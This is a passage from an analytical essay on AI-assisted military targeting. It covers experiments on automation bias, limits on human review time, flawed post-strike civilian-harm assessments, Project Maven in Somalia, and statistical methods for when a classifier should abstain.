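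These rates understate the influence of wrong advice, because it could change the minds only of people whose first answer was right. During practice, the cadets had scored 77 percent and the public 52 percent. If their first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate as in practice, cadets gave up about one right answer in nine when the AI contradicted them, and the public about one in three.

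On the same assumption, cadets shared the AI's mistake about 31 percent of the time. In 23 percent of cases they had already made the same mistake, and in 8 percent they changed their answer to match the AI's. Teaching them to recognise aircraft better could therefore have prevented more errors than teaching them to resist the AI's wrong recommendations.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, and conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. This is doubtful, because the percentages cover 516 rounds by cadets and 1,592 by the public, about as many as all the easier AI rounds together. They therefore appear to include people who were already right, got the same answer from the AI and had nothing to change.

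Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while the description made virtually no difference for the matched public. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-founded trust, which it often would be in real life. But in the experiment the researchers set the accuracy of the advice at random, whatever the description, so an empty assurance of testing swayed the cadets as much as a true one would have.

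The comparison has other limits. The cadets were students who volunteered for a little course credit, and nothing depended on their answers. The public was surveyed in 2022, three years before the cadets, and AI tools became much more familiar in between. The experiment measured only errors of commission, and it can't show that military education made the difference. Horowitz told Defense One that the result suggests training to reduce automation bias "could be effective", and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

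### An adviser that answered at random

Deference was far stronger in two simulations of drone warfare. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed participants eight greyscale images for 650 milliseconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian. They then showed one of the images again without its symbol, and participants had to identify it from memory as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, after which they answered again and chose whether to launch a missile. The robot had told them that it could be wrong, and they did not learn during the task which answers were right.

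In the first experiment, the 135 participants reversed 58.3 percent of their identifications when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 percent. In the second, the 423 participants reversed 67.3 percent, and their accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 percent, which is worse than chance. The robot's appearance made little difference. Participants changed their minds 65.1 percent of the time when a plain machine displayed its verdict in a text box and 67.9 percent of the time with a talking humanoid. Participants in the second experiment rated the robot's ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85.

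The participants were not soldiers, and Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military procedures. But, as in much target identification, participants had no way to check. The symbol had disappeared, so they could only compare the machine's confident recommendation with their own uncertain memory. In the easier aircraft rounds, by contrast, the evidence was still on the screen.

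In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues asked people whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without software that labelled what was in view. The labels had no significant effect in simple scenes where people trusted their own eyes. Writing for the Australian Army Research Centre, the researchers thought it premature to conclude that such software would have no effect in a real battle. An officer can see whether a man is holding a rifle but can't see from a phone record whether he belongs to an armed group, so the officer is likely to defer to the machine on the second question.

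Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they receive a recommendation, or providing one only on request. Such measures reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals. But deliberation would have to involve more than writing down an answer first, because participants in the drone and aircraft experiments had already done that. Answering first made independent judgment easier in those experiments than it is in real work, where an officer with a list of proposed targets usually starts from the machine's answer and may never form an independent one.

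### Military reviewers and explanations

The study closest to real targeting suggests that people trust machines too little. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, used a detailed replica of a working military system. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion". In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky explains that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if they expected many civilian casualties. The difference disappeared when the researchers gave participants more detail. Shereshevsky found no automation bias, but stresses that this is one study with clear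 limitations.

These results are good evidence that soldiers do not simply approve whatever a computer suggests. They are weaker evidence that review works, because willingness to approve measures caution, and a cautious reviewer can still approve the wrong targets. Participants also knew researchers were studying them, which may have made them more careful than they would be on a night shift.

The added detail can help or harm. An explanation that makes a reviewer equally more willing to approve right and wrong targets reduces aversion without improving decisions. At Minab, an explanation would probably have cited the site's military code, which was the error. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which simplistic or mentally demanding explanations made misplaced trust more likely, particularly among people who knew little about AI. The date of the latest image and the origin of the label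 would be more useful, because a reviewer can follow them up.

Familiarity with a machine may also affect how people respond to its advice. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with a robot or a human adviser, then faced a dilemma that set soldiers' lives against civilians'. Advice to minimise total deaths changed the answers of 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human. When those 30 cadets then received the opposite advice, 28 changed their answers again. Some may have done so simply because they were asked twice, and the dilemma had no right answer, so this was not automation bias. The results suggest that a familiar robot can be as persuasive as a familiar colleague, and that the latest recommendation strongly influences decisions.

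### What independent evidence adds

Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. A reviewer who checks each recommendation against independent evidence approves 95 percent of the right ones and 10 percent of the wrong ones. If the reviewer checks only half of them and accepts the rest, the reviewer approves 55 percent of the wrong ones. A reviewer who sees only the machine's own data, as with outdated records, is as likely to reject a right recommendation as a wrong one, and in this example rejects 5 percent of each.

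| Reviewer | Right targets approved | Wrong targets approved | Wrong share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees only the machine's data | 855 | 95 | 10% |
| Has independent evidence, checks half | 878 | 55 | 5.9% |
| Has independent evidence, checks all | 855 | 10 | 1.2% |

With full checking, the machine's error rate is multiplied by the reviewer's, so only one recommendation in a hundred is both wrong and approved. If reviewers have no independent evidence, they reject 45 valid targets, and the proportion of wrong targets on the list stays the same.

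The cadets had a guide and could see the aircraft, and their results fall between these cases. At their estimated rate of 31 percent, a single review would stop 69 of the 100 wrong targets and let through 31.

### Minutes per target

Checking takes time, and a fixed staff has only so much of it:

minutes per target = reviewers × minutes each works ÷ targets per day

Suppose ten reviewers each work eight hours a day and together receive 340 proposed targets a day. A full check takes an hour, enough to obtain a recent image, search public maps and find out who uses a building. The reviewers can then check 80 targets a day, and they approve the rest unexamined. As before, one proposal in ten is wrong, and a full check catches nine in ten of the wrong ones. The staffing and error rates are invented, but 340 targets a day is the average rate at which US forces struck Iran.

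| Targets per day | Minutes available for each | Share fully checked | Wrong proposals | Wrong proposals approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 240 | 100% | 2 | 0.2 |
| 80 | 60 | 100% | 8 | 0.8 |
| 340 | 14 | 24% | 34 | 27 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 8% | 100 | 93 |

When the number of targets rises from 80 to 340 a day, the workload grows about fourfold and the number of wrong approvals grows more than thirtyfold. The software is no less accurate at the higher rate, but the staff have no time to check the additional proposals, so they approve every wrong one among them. They could catch more errors by checking the most doubtful cases, provided that the wrong proposals look doubtful.

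Shereshevsky's own example assumes a larger increase, from 100 legitimate targets a year identified by people to 50 a day generated by an AI system, about 180 times as many. He worries mainly that even a lawful and accurate list that long would remove a restraint that limited capacity used to impose.

A force can review targets carefully even at high tempo if it has enough reviewers. In the example, 43 reviewers could give each of 340 targets a full hour. Twenty Maven users reportedly matched an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000 people, and a force that saves that much labour can use some of it for checking. More reviewers won't help, however, when a target will move within minutes or when a new image takes a day to arrive.

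### Safeguard or formality

Military leaders tend to treat human approval as what keeps AI targeting acceptable. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, told Task & Purpose that what matters most is whether AI supports or controls the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it. Admiral Cooper of Central Command promised in a statement carried by Newswav that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". They have a reasonable case, because a person can know things missing from the database, can refuse, and can answer for the decision afterwards. The cadets' resistance to most wrong advice and the Israeli participants' caution support this case.

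Critics reply that a person can formally make a decision without really controlling it. A Just Security article argues that over-reliance and the loss of skills can undermine human control, especially in fast operations, and cites Lavender, whose users reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name. War on the Rocks (2026) attributes the problem to institutions. If commanders reward speed and apparent certainty, AI-enabled procedures will narrow the options before anyone realises there was a choice. An officer who sees three options can't weigh a fourth that the software left out. The aircraft and drone experiments could not detect this narrowing because they showed people one object and one recommendation at a time. Kahn and colleagues accept that standing procedures which tell staff to trust a system too much could do harm even if no individual is biased.

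Witnesses at a congressional hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026 said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. It lists nobody from the Pentagon or the companies that build the software, which are most likely to hold records of how reviewers perform.

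The critics' argument is stronger where reviewers see only the machine's data or have a few minutes for each target, because even a conscientious officer can't catch many errors under those conditions. Approval can be a strong safeguard when reviewers have both time and independent evidence. There isn't enough evidence to tell which of these situations matches how armed forces work now. Rejection rates alone would not settle this, since a reviewer who rejects 2 percent of proposals may have been given a very accurate list or may be approving targets without checking them.

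A planted-error test would be more informative. During an exercise, organisers could add false proposals, such as a barracks that has become a school, to a realistic list of targets. They could then vary the number of targets per day and count how many of the false ones reviewers catch. If reviewers still catch a high share as the workload rises, their approval is a real safeguard. With 50 planted errors at each workload, a fall from 70 to 40 percent would be more than three standard errors, too large to put down to chance. The organisers could also hide the machine's label from half the reviewers to measure how much it influences them, and include protected sites that the software had failed to mark to measure errors of omission, which the aircraft experiments left out.

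## What happens after a strike, and why errors go uncorrected

After a real strike, somebody has to find out what the weapon hit, whereas the organisers of an exercise with planted errors already know which targets are false. Armed forces often investigate a strike with the same video and assumptions that led them to attack. As a result, many mistakes never lead to corrections in the databases, rules and habits that caused them, and a targeting system can look accurate because nobody has counted its errors.

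### How correction is supposed to work

The US military assesses the damage from a strike in up to three stages, according to Cohen's CNN report on the Minab school, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. The first two establish whether the weapon hit and damaged the intended target. In the third, analysts, typically from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence to work out what happened. The third stage is the most likely to reveal a false belief about the target, because the first two can confirm that a missile hit the intended building even when that building is a school.

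Reports of civilian deaths start a separate process. *“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) describes how it worked during the air war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. An allegation could come from a news report, a social media post or the unit that carried out the strike, but most came from Airwars. Officers looked for a strike at the alleged time and place, then reviewed the target file, the video and the chat logs. If they thought the strike had more likely than not harmed a civilian, they called the allegation "credible", checked whether the strike had complied with the rules, and could recommend changes. Otherwise they called the allegation "non-credible" and generally did nothing more.

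An error is corrected only if someone reports the harm, officers match the report to a strike, they accept the report, and someone fixes the cause. If each of these four steps succeeds 60 percent of the time, about 13 percent of errors are corrected.

### Assessments that reuse the strike's own evidence

In March 2017, the US-led coalition hit four sites in the Syrian town of Tabqa that it had listed as two Islamic State headquarters, a weapons factory and a police station. Initial damage assessments indicated that the strikes had gone as planned. After allegations of civilian deaths, reviewers looked more closely and found that the case for one headquarters rested on a single report from the previous October. The intelligence on the weapons factory was 10 and 28 months old and described the building's earlier use as a bakery, and the building listed as a police station had been a fire station.

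The coalition accepted that the strikes on the two headquarters had killed ten civilians. It rejected the claims about the bakery and the fire station for "insufficient evidence", although graphic photographs and videos were online. Reviewers had no footage of the fire station strike. They had two minutes of footage from after the bakery strike. Heat and smoke obscured part of it, and the reviewers saw no human activity.

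Let *d* be the probability that a video would show casualties if there were any. Seeing none multiplies the odds of casualties by 1 − *d*. If *d* is 10 percent and an allegation was as likely to be true as false, the probability that it is true falls only from 50 to 47 percent. That is below the "more likely than not" standard, so officers call the allegation non-credible and add no deaths to the official count. The coalition rejected about 1,100 of the allegations in the files that Khan obtained. If one in five of those was true, the count omits about 220 real cases.

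A mistaken assessment can also lead directly to more strikes. In November 2016, a special operations task force north of Raqqa saw white bags in a walled compound and took them for ammonium nitrate, which bomb-makers use in explosives. It struck a truck leaving the compound, saw what looked like secondary explosions, and got approval to hit three buildings. Analysts later found that there had been no ammonium nitrate and no secondary explosions, only a blast reflected by a nearby building. The compound was probably a cotton gin, and the analysts accepted that two civilians had died. The review recommended against a full investigation on the grounds that it would not "illuminate any new information or lessons learned". Almost five years later, the strike cell in Kabul also mistook a large blast for proof of explosives.

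The belief that led to a strike can determine whether the military counts the dead as civilians. After a 2019 strike in Baghuz, Syria, the unit that had ordered it also assessed the casualties. Central Command later acknowledged four civilian deaths and left another 60 people unclassified, partly because women and children in Islamic State sometimes took up arms. *Total Whitewash* (Turse, 2026) reports a similar dispute over a Pentagon report that counted no civilian deaths in US strikes on boats. Government officials who spoke to Turse called the report a "joke".

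### What Khan found at the sites

Azmat Khan, an investigative reporter for The New York Times, sued the Pentagon to obtain its assessments of civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018, and received more than 1,300. Her 2021 investigation compared them with reporting at the sites of 60 incidents that the military had called credible and about three dozen others that it had rejected or not yet assessed.

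| | Cases the military called credible | Sites the Times visited |
|---|---|---|
| Misidentification of civilians as combatants | 4% | 17% |
| Failure to detect civilians | about 20% | 37% |
| Children among the dead or injured | 27% | 62% |

If the 17 percent refers to the 60 credible incidents, Khan found about ten misidentifications among them. The military had recorded only eight or nine in all of its roughly 200 credible cases. Misidentification also accounted for nearly a third of civilian deaths and injuries, though Hathaway and Khan don't make clear whether that share refers to the visited sites or to the military's own cases. Either way, these mistakes caused a disproportionate share of the casualties.

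Reporters could investigate best where survivors were available and the damage was easy to find, so the sites they visited were not a random sample, and the gap between 4 and 17 percent may overstate how many misidentifications the military missed. But there is good reason to expect the military to miss many, because a misidentified family looks on the strike video like the enemy the crew expected. A person who enters the target area between a weapon's release and its impact is easy to see on the video. Such cases made up more than half of those the military found credible, but only 10 percent of the casualties it acknowledged. Planners who chose improvements from these records would therefore spend too much effort on late arrivals and too little on mistaken identity.

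The 2015 strike on Basim Razzo's home in Mosul shows how little a later review may recover. On 21 September, the coalition bombed two family houses that it had identified as an Islamic State coordination centre, killing Razzo's wife, daughter, brother and nephew. Analysts had seen up to seven men outside. Some opened and closed a gate for cars, which the analysts interpreted as "some access control". They had seen no weapons, but the explanation in the file was that Islamic State kept its weapons out of sight.

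That explanation made the absence of visible weapons seem neutral, when it favoured a family. Suppose weapons are visible at 40 percent of such headquarters and at 5 percent of ordinary houses. Seeing none is then only about 0.63 times as likely at a headquarters as at an ordinary house (a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.95). It would be neutral only if weapons were visible equally often at both.

The military's review is dated February 2017, 17 months after the strike. A New York Times article by a relative, the Yale professor Zareena Grewal, helped prompt it. Families without a relative who could publish such an article had less chance of getting a review. An equipment error had left no recording, so the reviewers relied on what the original analysts had written. They conceded that more video might have revealed women and domestic activity, but still concluded that what the analysts had seen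 "provided confidence that the facility was not occupied by a family".

Larry Lewis, who saw the Barisha attack as part of a 20-year pattern, co-wrote *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022) for the research organisation CNA. The report draws on thousands of incidents in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen to define the mechanisms that led to civilian harm. In one incident, a pilot had information about a threat but associated it with the wrong place, where there were civilians and friendly forces. The report calls this "misassociation". Better image recognition would not have prevented it, because the pilot was mistaken about where the threat was. The report classified these mechanisms to find specific problems that AI could help solve. This is a reasonable way to choose tools for protecting civilians, but it depends on investigators having recorded the right cause.

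### Somalia before and after Maven

The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so outsiders have to look for its effects in overall casualty figures. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) compares the two years before Project Maven reached Somalia in December 2017 with the two years after. The Intercept published the analysis with Airwars, which supplied the data from its records of alleged US strikes. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the counts.

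| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Shabibi concluded that there was no evidence that Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. He did not conclude that Maven had caused the rise, and named other factors that had contributed. A Palantir spokesperson replied that Maven's technology was critical to deterrence and to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The article includes no response from the Pentagon.

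Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher death rate per strike accounts for the other 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from roughly 9 of 64 to a little over 30 of 153, but chance alone would produce a difference that large about a quarter of the time.

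A policy change could explain both increases. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump designated parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, strikes had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019) notes that reported strikes then rose sharply. Shabibi's "before" period therefore includes nine months under the new rules. Splitting the data at both March and December 2017 would test Maven's effect better, because any effect should appear as a second change after December.

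Later strike counts also suggest that policy drove the changes. Task & Purpose cites Airwars data showing 219 strikes in Trump's first term and 51 in Joe Biden's four years, when Maven was spreading through the military. In the first year of Trump's second term there were at least 125, according to New America figures cited by ProPublica. There had been at least 104 more in 2026 by the end of November (DeCamp, *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*, 2026). Maven's early software is also unlikely to have caused a sudden rise, because special operations troops in Somalia had found it useless and disconnected it. Maven could still have increased the effect of the looser rules later, because a commander with more freedom to strike needs targets.

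Shabibi's narrower conclusion is sound, since a large improvement in accuracy should have reduced deaths per strike unless the looser rules offset it. But the counts are uncertain. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that broad inclusion criteria, which help hold the US accountable, also risk blaming it for other countries' attacks. The two periods add up to at least 104 deaths in four years, but Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an archived page from 2025, gives a minimum of 91 for all declared or likely US actions since 2007, so the new analysis probably includes cases with weaker attribution.

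The military's own figures are a worse guide. US Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian deaths from more than a decade of operations in Somalia, according to The Intercept (2020). Both victims, a woman and a child, died near El Buur in April 2018, in a strike that the command had announced as killing five "terrorists" and no civilians. The Intercept (2019) reports that the correction took a year. The Pentagon's inquiry found that the strike had followed standard procedures, which suggests that the procedures themselves were flawed. In 2025, the command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm, which will make future comparisons of this kind harder.

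### The civilian-harm programme and the Minab review

The Kabul strike and the Times investigation led the Pentagon to adopt a broader plan for correcting errors in 2022, called Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response. According to ProPublica, about 200 people worked on it, including about 30 at a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Their job was to map where civilians were before an operation, analyse reports of harm afterwards and turn the findings into training. At one command, Admiral Frank Bradley ordered "comprehensive lookbacks" at mistaken strikes and used the results to require changes, according to notes by Wes Bryant, a former adviser at the centre.

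Former staff say that about 90 percent of the programme had been cut by March 2026. Central Command's team of ten shrank to one, and the command refilled a few posts for the war in Iran. Critics of the programme had argued that the laws of war and existing procedures already protected civilians, and that more oversight could have a "chilling effect" on commanders. Former staff believe the programme could have made a difference in Iran, because they would have updated the no-strike list months earlier. This is plausible but uncertain, because the Minab entry was still wrong when the cuts came, more than two years after the programme began.

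After the strike on the school, the military completed the first two stages of damage assessment within a week. Cohen reports that it had not ordered the third by early July, although his sources said such a review almost always follows a notable strike immediately. Central Command had also restricted the findings of its separate investigation to a handful of officers, so commanders still launching strikes could not learn from them.

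A US official told Cohen that the independent investigation replaced the third stage and that the two could not run at the same time. One of his sources said they could have. The official's explanation is partly persuasive, because the DIA may have been partly responsible for the outdated entry and should not be the only judge of it. But an investigation into who was at fault can take months, and a warning about old records is useful immediately. Sources also said leaders did not want another embarrassing DIA assessment after an earlier one contradicted the president's claims about strikes on Iranian nuclear sites.

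A rough estimate of the cost of delay is

repeated errors = strikes per day × share with the same flaw × days until correction

At 340 strikes a day, a flaw that affects one strike in a thousand would cause about two wrong strikes if it were corrected after seven days, and about 13 if it were corrected after 38 days, the length of the bombing campaign. Stewart and Ali reported that the senators who demanded the findings in July also asked for a plan to prevent a repetition.

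The Pentagon still acknowledges some civilian deaths. In August 2026, it accepted that two strikes in Yemen had killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). Airwars notes that the official report followed the group's own strike-by-strike documentation.

Oversight of the software is also thin. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the Pentagon's responsible-AI office had filled three of its 10 authorised posts as of February 2026 (Oliverio, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and the Pentagon accepted both of the GAO's recommendations. Individual services and agencies carry out much of the work,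 according to the GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, so the office's low staffing does not by itself show that targeting software goes unchecked. But when the GAO asked 10 parts of the department about one AI use each, three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the output (EconoTimes, *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*, 2026).

### How unrecorded errors become training labels

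Uncorrected errors do further damage if developers use records of past strikes to train or test software. Suppose a force has struck 100 gated houses as enemy headquarters, but only 30 were headquarters and the other 70 were homes. If reviewers discovered only five of the homes, the records still label 65 homes as headquarters.

| Program | Score against the records | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
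| Labels every house a headquarters | 95% | 30% |
| Labels every house correctly | 35% | 100% |

The perfect program matches the records on only the 30 real headquarters and the five discovered homes. Developers who trusted the test would reject that program and choose the one that would attack every home. Training on the same records would teach a program to make the original analysts' mistake. Adding more records of this kind would not help. Random labelling errors partly cancel out in a large dataset, but these errors all record a home as a headquarters, because homes with gates and male visitors misled the analysts.

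The same problem can distort comparisons between systems. Let *a* be the true share of a system's identifications that are right, and *r* the share of its errors that somebody records. If everyone counts the unrecorded errors as successes, then

apparent accuracy = 1 − *r*(1 − *a*)

The value of *r* can differ greatly between places. Airwars found that the US conceded only 3 percent of even the most conservative estimates of civilian harm in the battle of Deir Ezzor, compared with over a third of the alleged casualties in the battle of Mosul. If targeting errors come to light at similar rates, a system that is right 90 percent of the time in a place like Mosul would appear about 97 percent accurate. A system that is right only 80 percent of the time in a place like Deir Ezzor, where fewer people check the results, would appear more than 99 percent accurate.

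There is no public evidence that Maven's developers have used strike outcomes in this way. In the pictures used to train its image-recognition models, a label such as "truck" is fairly easy to check, but labels such as "headquarters" or "militant" are riskier because they usually record somebody's inference. Maven's early setting was also poor for finding errors. Its first models learned from thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, which the official in charge of integrating the software called "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars.

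Developers could reduce the problem by labelling unverified strikes "unknown" instead of "correct". To measure accuracy, a force would also have to investigate a random sample of strikes, including those nobody complained about, using evidence not used in the decision to attack. If investigators checked 200 strikes and found 30 wrong, they could estimate the error rate at 15 percent, give or take 5 points. They would be unable to reach some sites during the fighting and would have to use satellite images or phone interviews instead. But Khan's reporting covered the sites of more than 100 incidents in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan, while the files she obtained showed that US military officials had visited only one site, so the military could investigate far more.

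## When a system should decline to identify

The label "unknown" is useful before a strike as well as in the records afterwards. A system abstains when it declines to classify or act because the evidence is insufficient, and reports that it has done so. Statisticians have worked out when a program should abstain, and the law of war has rules for cases of doubt. Neither helps much if the system is confident and wrong, or if nobody has to respond when there is doubt.

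### Chow's rule

In 1970 C. K. Chow published a rule for when a recognition program should refuse to answer. Let *p* be the probability that an identification is right, *W* the cost of acting on a wrong one and *H* the cost of holding back. If a correct action costs nothing, acting costs (1 − *p*)*W* on average. Acting is therefore better only when (1 − *p*)*W* < *H*, which means

*p* > 1 − *H*/*W*

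If a wrong action does 100 units of harm and holding back does 1, the confidence threshold for acting is 1 − 1/100, or 99 percent. At 97 percent confidence, acting would do 3 units of harm on average, three times as much as holding back.

*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the general form of the rule, with a penalty of 1 for an error and *c* for a rejection. The program rejects a case when the most probable class has a probability of 1 − *c* or less. If *c* is 0.2, it names a class only when that class is more than 80 percent probable. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that such a program doesn't need the exact probability, because it would make the same decision at 88 percent as at 96 percent.

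A fixed *H* suits cases in which holding back has the same consequence whatever the object is, such as an analyst spending another hour looking at a building. When the object could be an approaching missile, holding fire does no harm if it is a friendly jet but may lead to many deaths if it is a missile. That is why the threshold in the Patriot example was only about 9 percent, and why the confidence the rule requires varies between targets.

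The costs are also hard to state, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that developers usually don't know them in practice. But a decision to strike implies a judgment about these costs, even if no one puts a number on a wrongful death. Under the rule, a commander who is willing to strike at 90 percent confidence treats a wrong strike as at most ten times as bad as holding back.

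Chow assumed that the program has the true probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that the rule performs poorly when the estimates contain significant errors. If a system identifies 1,000 objects with 99.5 percent confidence and is well calibrated, five identifications are wrong, and acting on all of them produces a total loss of 500, compared with 1,000 for holding back. If the system is right only 90 percent of the time, 100 identifications are wrong and the loss from acting is 10,000. The rule would still have the system act on all of them, because every score is above the threshold.

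Checking calibration at such high confidence takes many verified cases. Even if a system makes no mistakes in a test, the test must include 299 verified cases to show that the error rate is below 1 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level (0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05). A force that seldom investigates its own strikes won't have that many verified cases.

### Risk against coverage

A developer who can't quantify the harms can still measure how much the error rate falls as a system answers fewer cases. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, define a selective classifier as one that gives no answer when its confidence score is below a threshold. Its coverage is the share of cases it answers, and its selective risk is the error rate among those answers.

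The table shows an invented classifier that would be right on 900 of 1,000 images if it had to answer them all.

| Coverage | Images answered | Wrong answers | Selective risk | Selective risk with a perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 10% |
| 95% | 950 | 80 | 8.4% | 5.3% |
| 80% | 800 | 40 | 5% | 0% |
| 50% | 500 | 10 | 2% | 0% |
| 20% | 200 | 2 | 1% | 0% |

A perfect ranking would put all 900 correct identifications ahead of the 100 wrong ones, so errors would appear only when coverage passed 90 percent. Rabanser and Papernot trace the shortfall from this ideal to five sources: inherently ambiguous evidence, a model too weak for the task, poor ranking, too few test examples, and practical imperfections such as distribution shift. Better software can't remove ambiguity that is in the evidence itself, as with the jugs in the Kabul video.

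The average also doesn't show how accurate the extra answers are. Raising coverage from 50 to 80 percent adds 300 answers, of which 30 are wrong. Under Chow's penalties of 100 for a wrong answer and 1 for declining to answer, giving those 300 answers adds a total penalty of 3,000, while declining all of them would add 300.

Calibration helps a system decide when to decline, but less than developers often assume. If a network assigns 95 percent confidence to a correctly identified launcher and 97 percent to a lorry it mistakes for one, rescaling might change the scores to 80 and 84 percent. The lorry still ranks higher, so any threshold that admits the launcher also admits the lorry. In Rabanser and Papernot's tests on artificial data and on vision and language benchmarks, dividing the raw scores by a constant improved calibration but not ranking, while methods that used more of the model's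 features or combined several models did better. A force needs good ranking to keep errors low at a useful level of coverage, and calibration to show where to set the threshold.

### Learning to defer

A selective classifier uses only its own confidence. In learning to defer, developers also train the system on how well people perform the same task, so that it passes on the cases a person is likely to judge better. If *p* is the probability that the machine is right about a case, *q* the probability that the analyst is right, and *k* the cost of the analyst's time as a fraction of the cost of an error, the system defers when

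*q* − *k* > *p*

With *k* at 0.05, a network with 70 percent confidence in its identification of a tank in snow should defer to an analyst who gets such images right 90 percent of the time. If a program has the same confidence in its judgment of someone's phone records, but the analyst sees only those records and is right 60 percent of the time, the program should not defer.

Neither the machine nor the analyst is anywhere near 99 percent on the phone records, so the right decision may be not to act. A system that can only choose between their answers will produce an identification anyway. Both the machine and the analyst need the option to decline to identify.

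Training also requires many cases where developers know both the correct answer and the analyst's answer. The value of *q* can change after training. An analyst who is right 90 percent of the time with an hour for each case may do much worse with 14 minutes, and the system will keep deferring as before.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible labels instead of a single one, and guarantees how often the set contains the true label. Statisticians also call this frequency "coverage", though it differs from the share of cases answered.

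Developers first take *n* labelled images that they did not use in training. For each one, they compute a score of 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the true label, so a high score means the network did badly. They sort the scores and choose the *k*th smallest as a cut-off, where

*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up

and *α* is the share of misses they will tolerate. With 99 images and an *α* of 10 percent, *k* is 90. If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the set for a new image includes every label to which the network gives at least 15 percent.

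If the system assigns an image 96 percent for "launcher", it gives the image only that label. If it assigns 60 percent for "launcher", 30 for "lorry" and 10 for "farm machinery", it gives the image the first two labels, which amounts to "cannot tell".

The guarantee follows from a counting argument. If the new image comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In 90 of those places it is no higher than the cut-off, so the set contains the true label at least 90 percent of the time. This holds even if the network is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, although a poor network produces larger sets.

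The guarantee is an average over all images, which is a serious weakness for targeting. Among 1,000 images, it allows 100 misses. If 500 images get a single label and all the misses fall among them, 20 percent of the single-label answers are wrong, and those are the answers a force would act on. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) addresses this by jointly bounding the error rate among accepted cases and the share of cases accepted. Its theory doesn't cover distribution shift.

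### Guarantees when conditions change

Suppose developers choose the cut-off of 0.85 using desert images, and the force then fights in snow. If 40 percent of the snowy images score above the cut-off, the sets contain the true label only 60 percent of the time, although the software's documentation states 90 percent. The counting argument fails because a new image is no longer equally likely to fall at any place in the ranking.

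One remedy is to reweight the calibration data. Developers give each old image a weight *w*, equal to how common such images are in the new conditions divided by how common they were in the old. According to *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026), large weights may require larger calibration samples, and capping them generally introduces bias. A standard measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

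*n*ₑ = (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*²

If 10 of 1,000 labelled calibration images show snow but half the new images do, reweighting gives each snowy calibration image a weight of 50 and each of the others about 0.5. This reduces the effective sample size from 1,000 to about 40. If no calibration images show snow, reweighting can't help.

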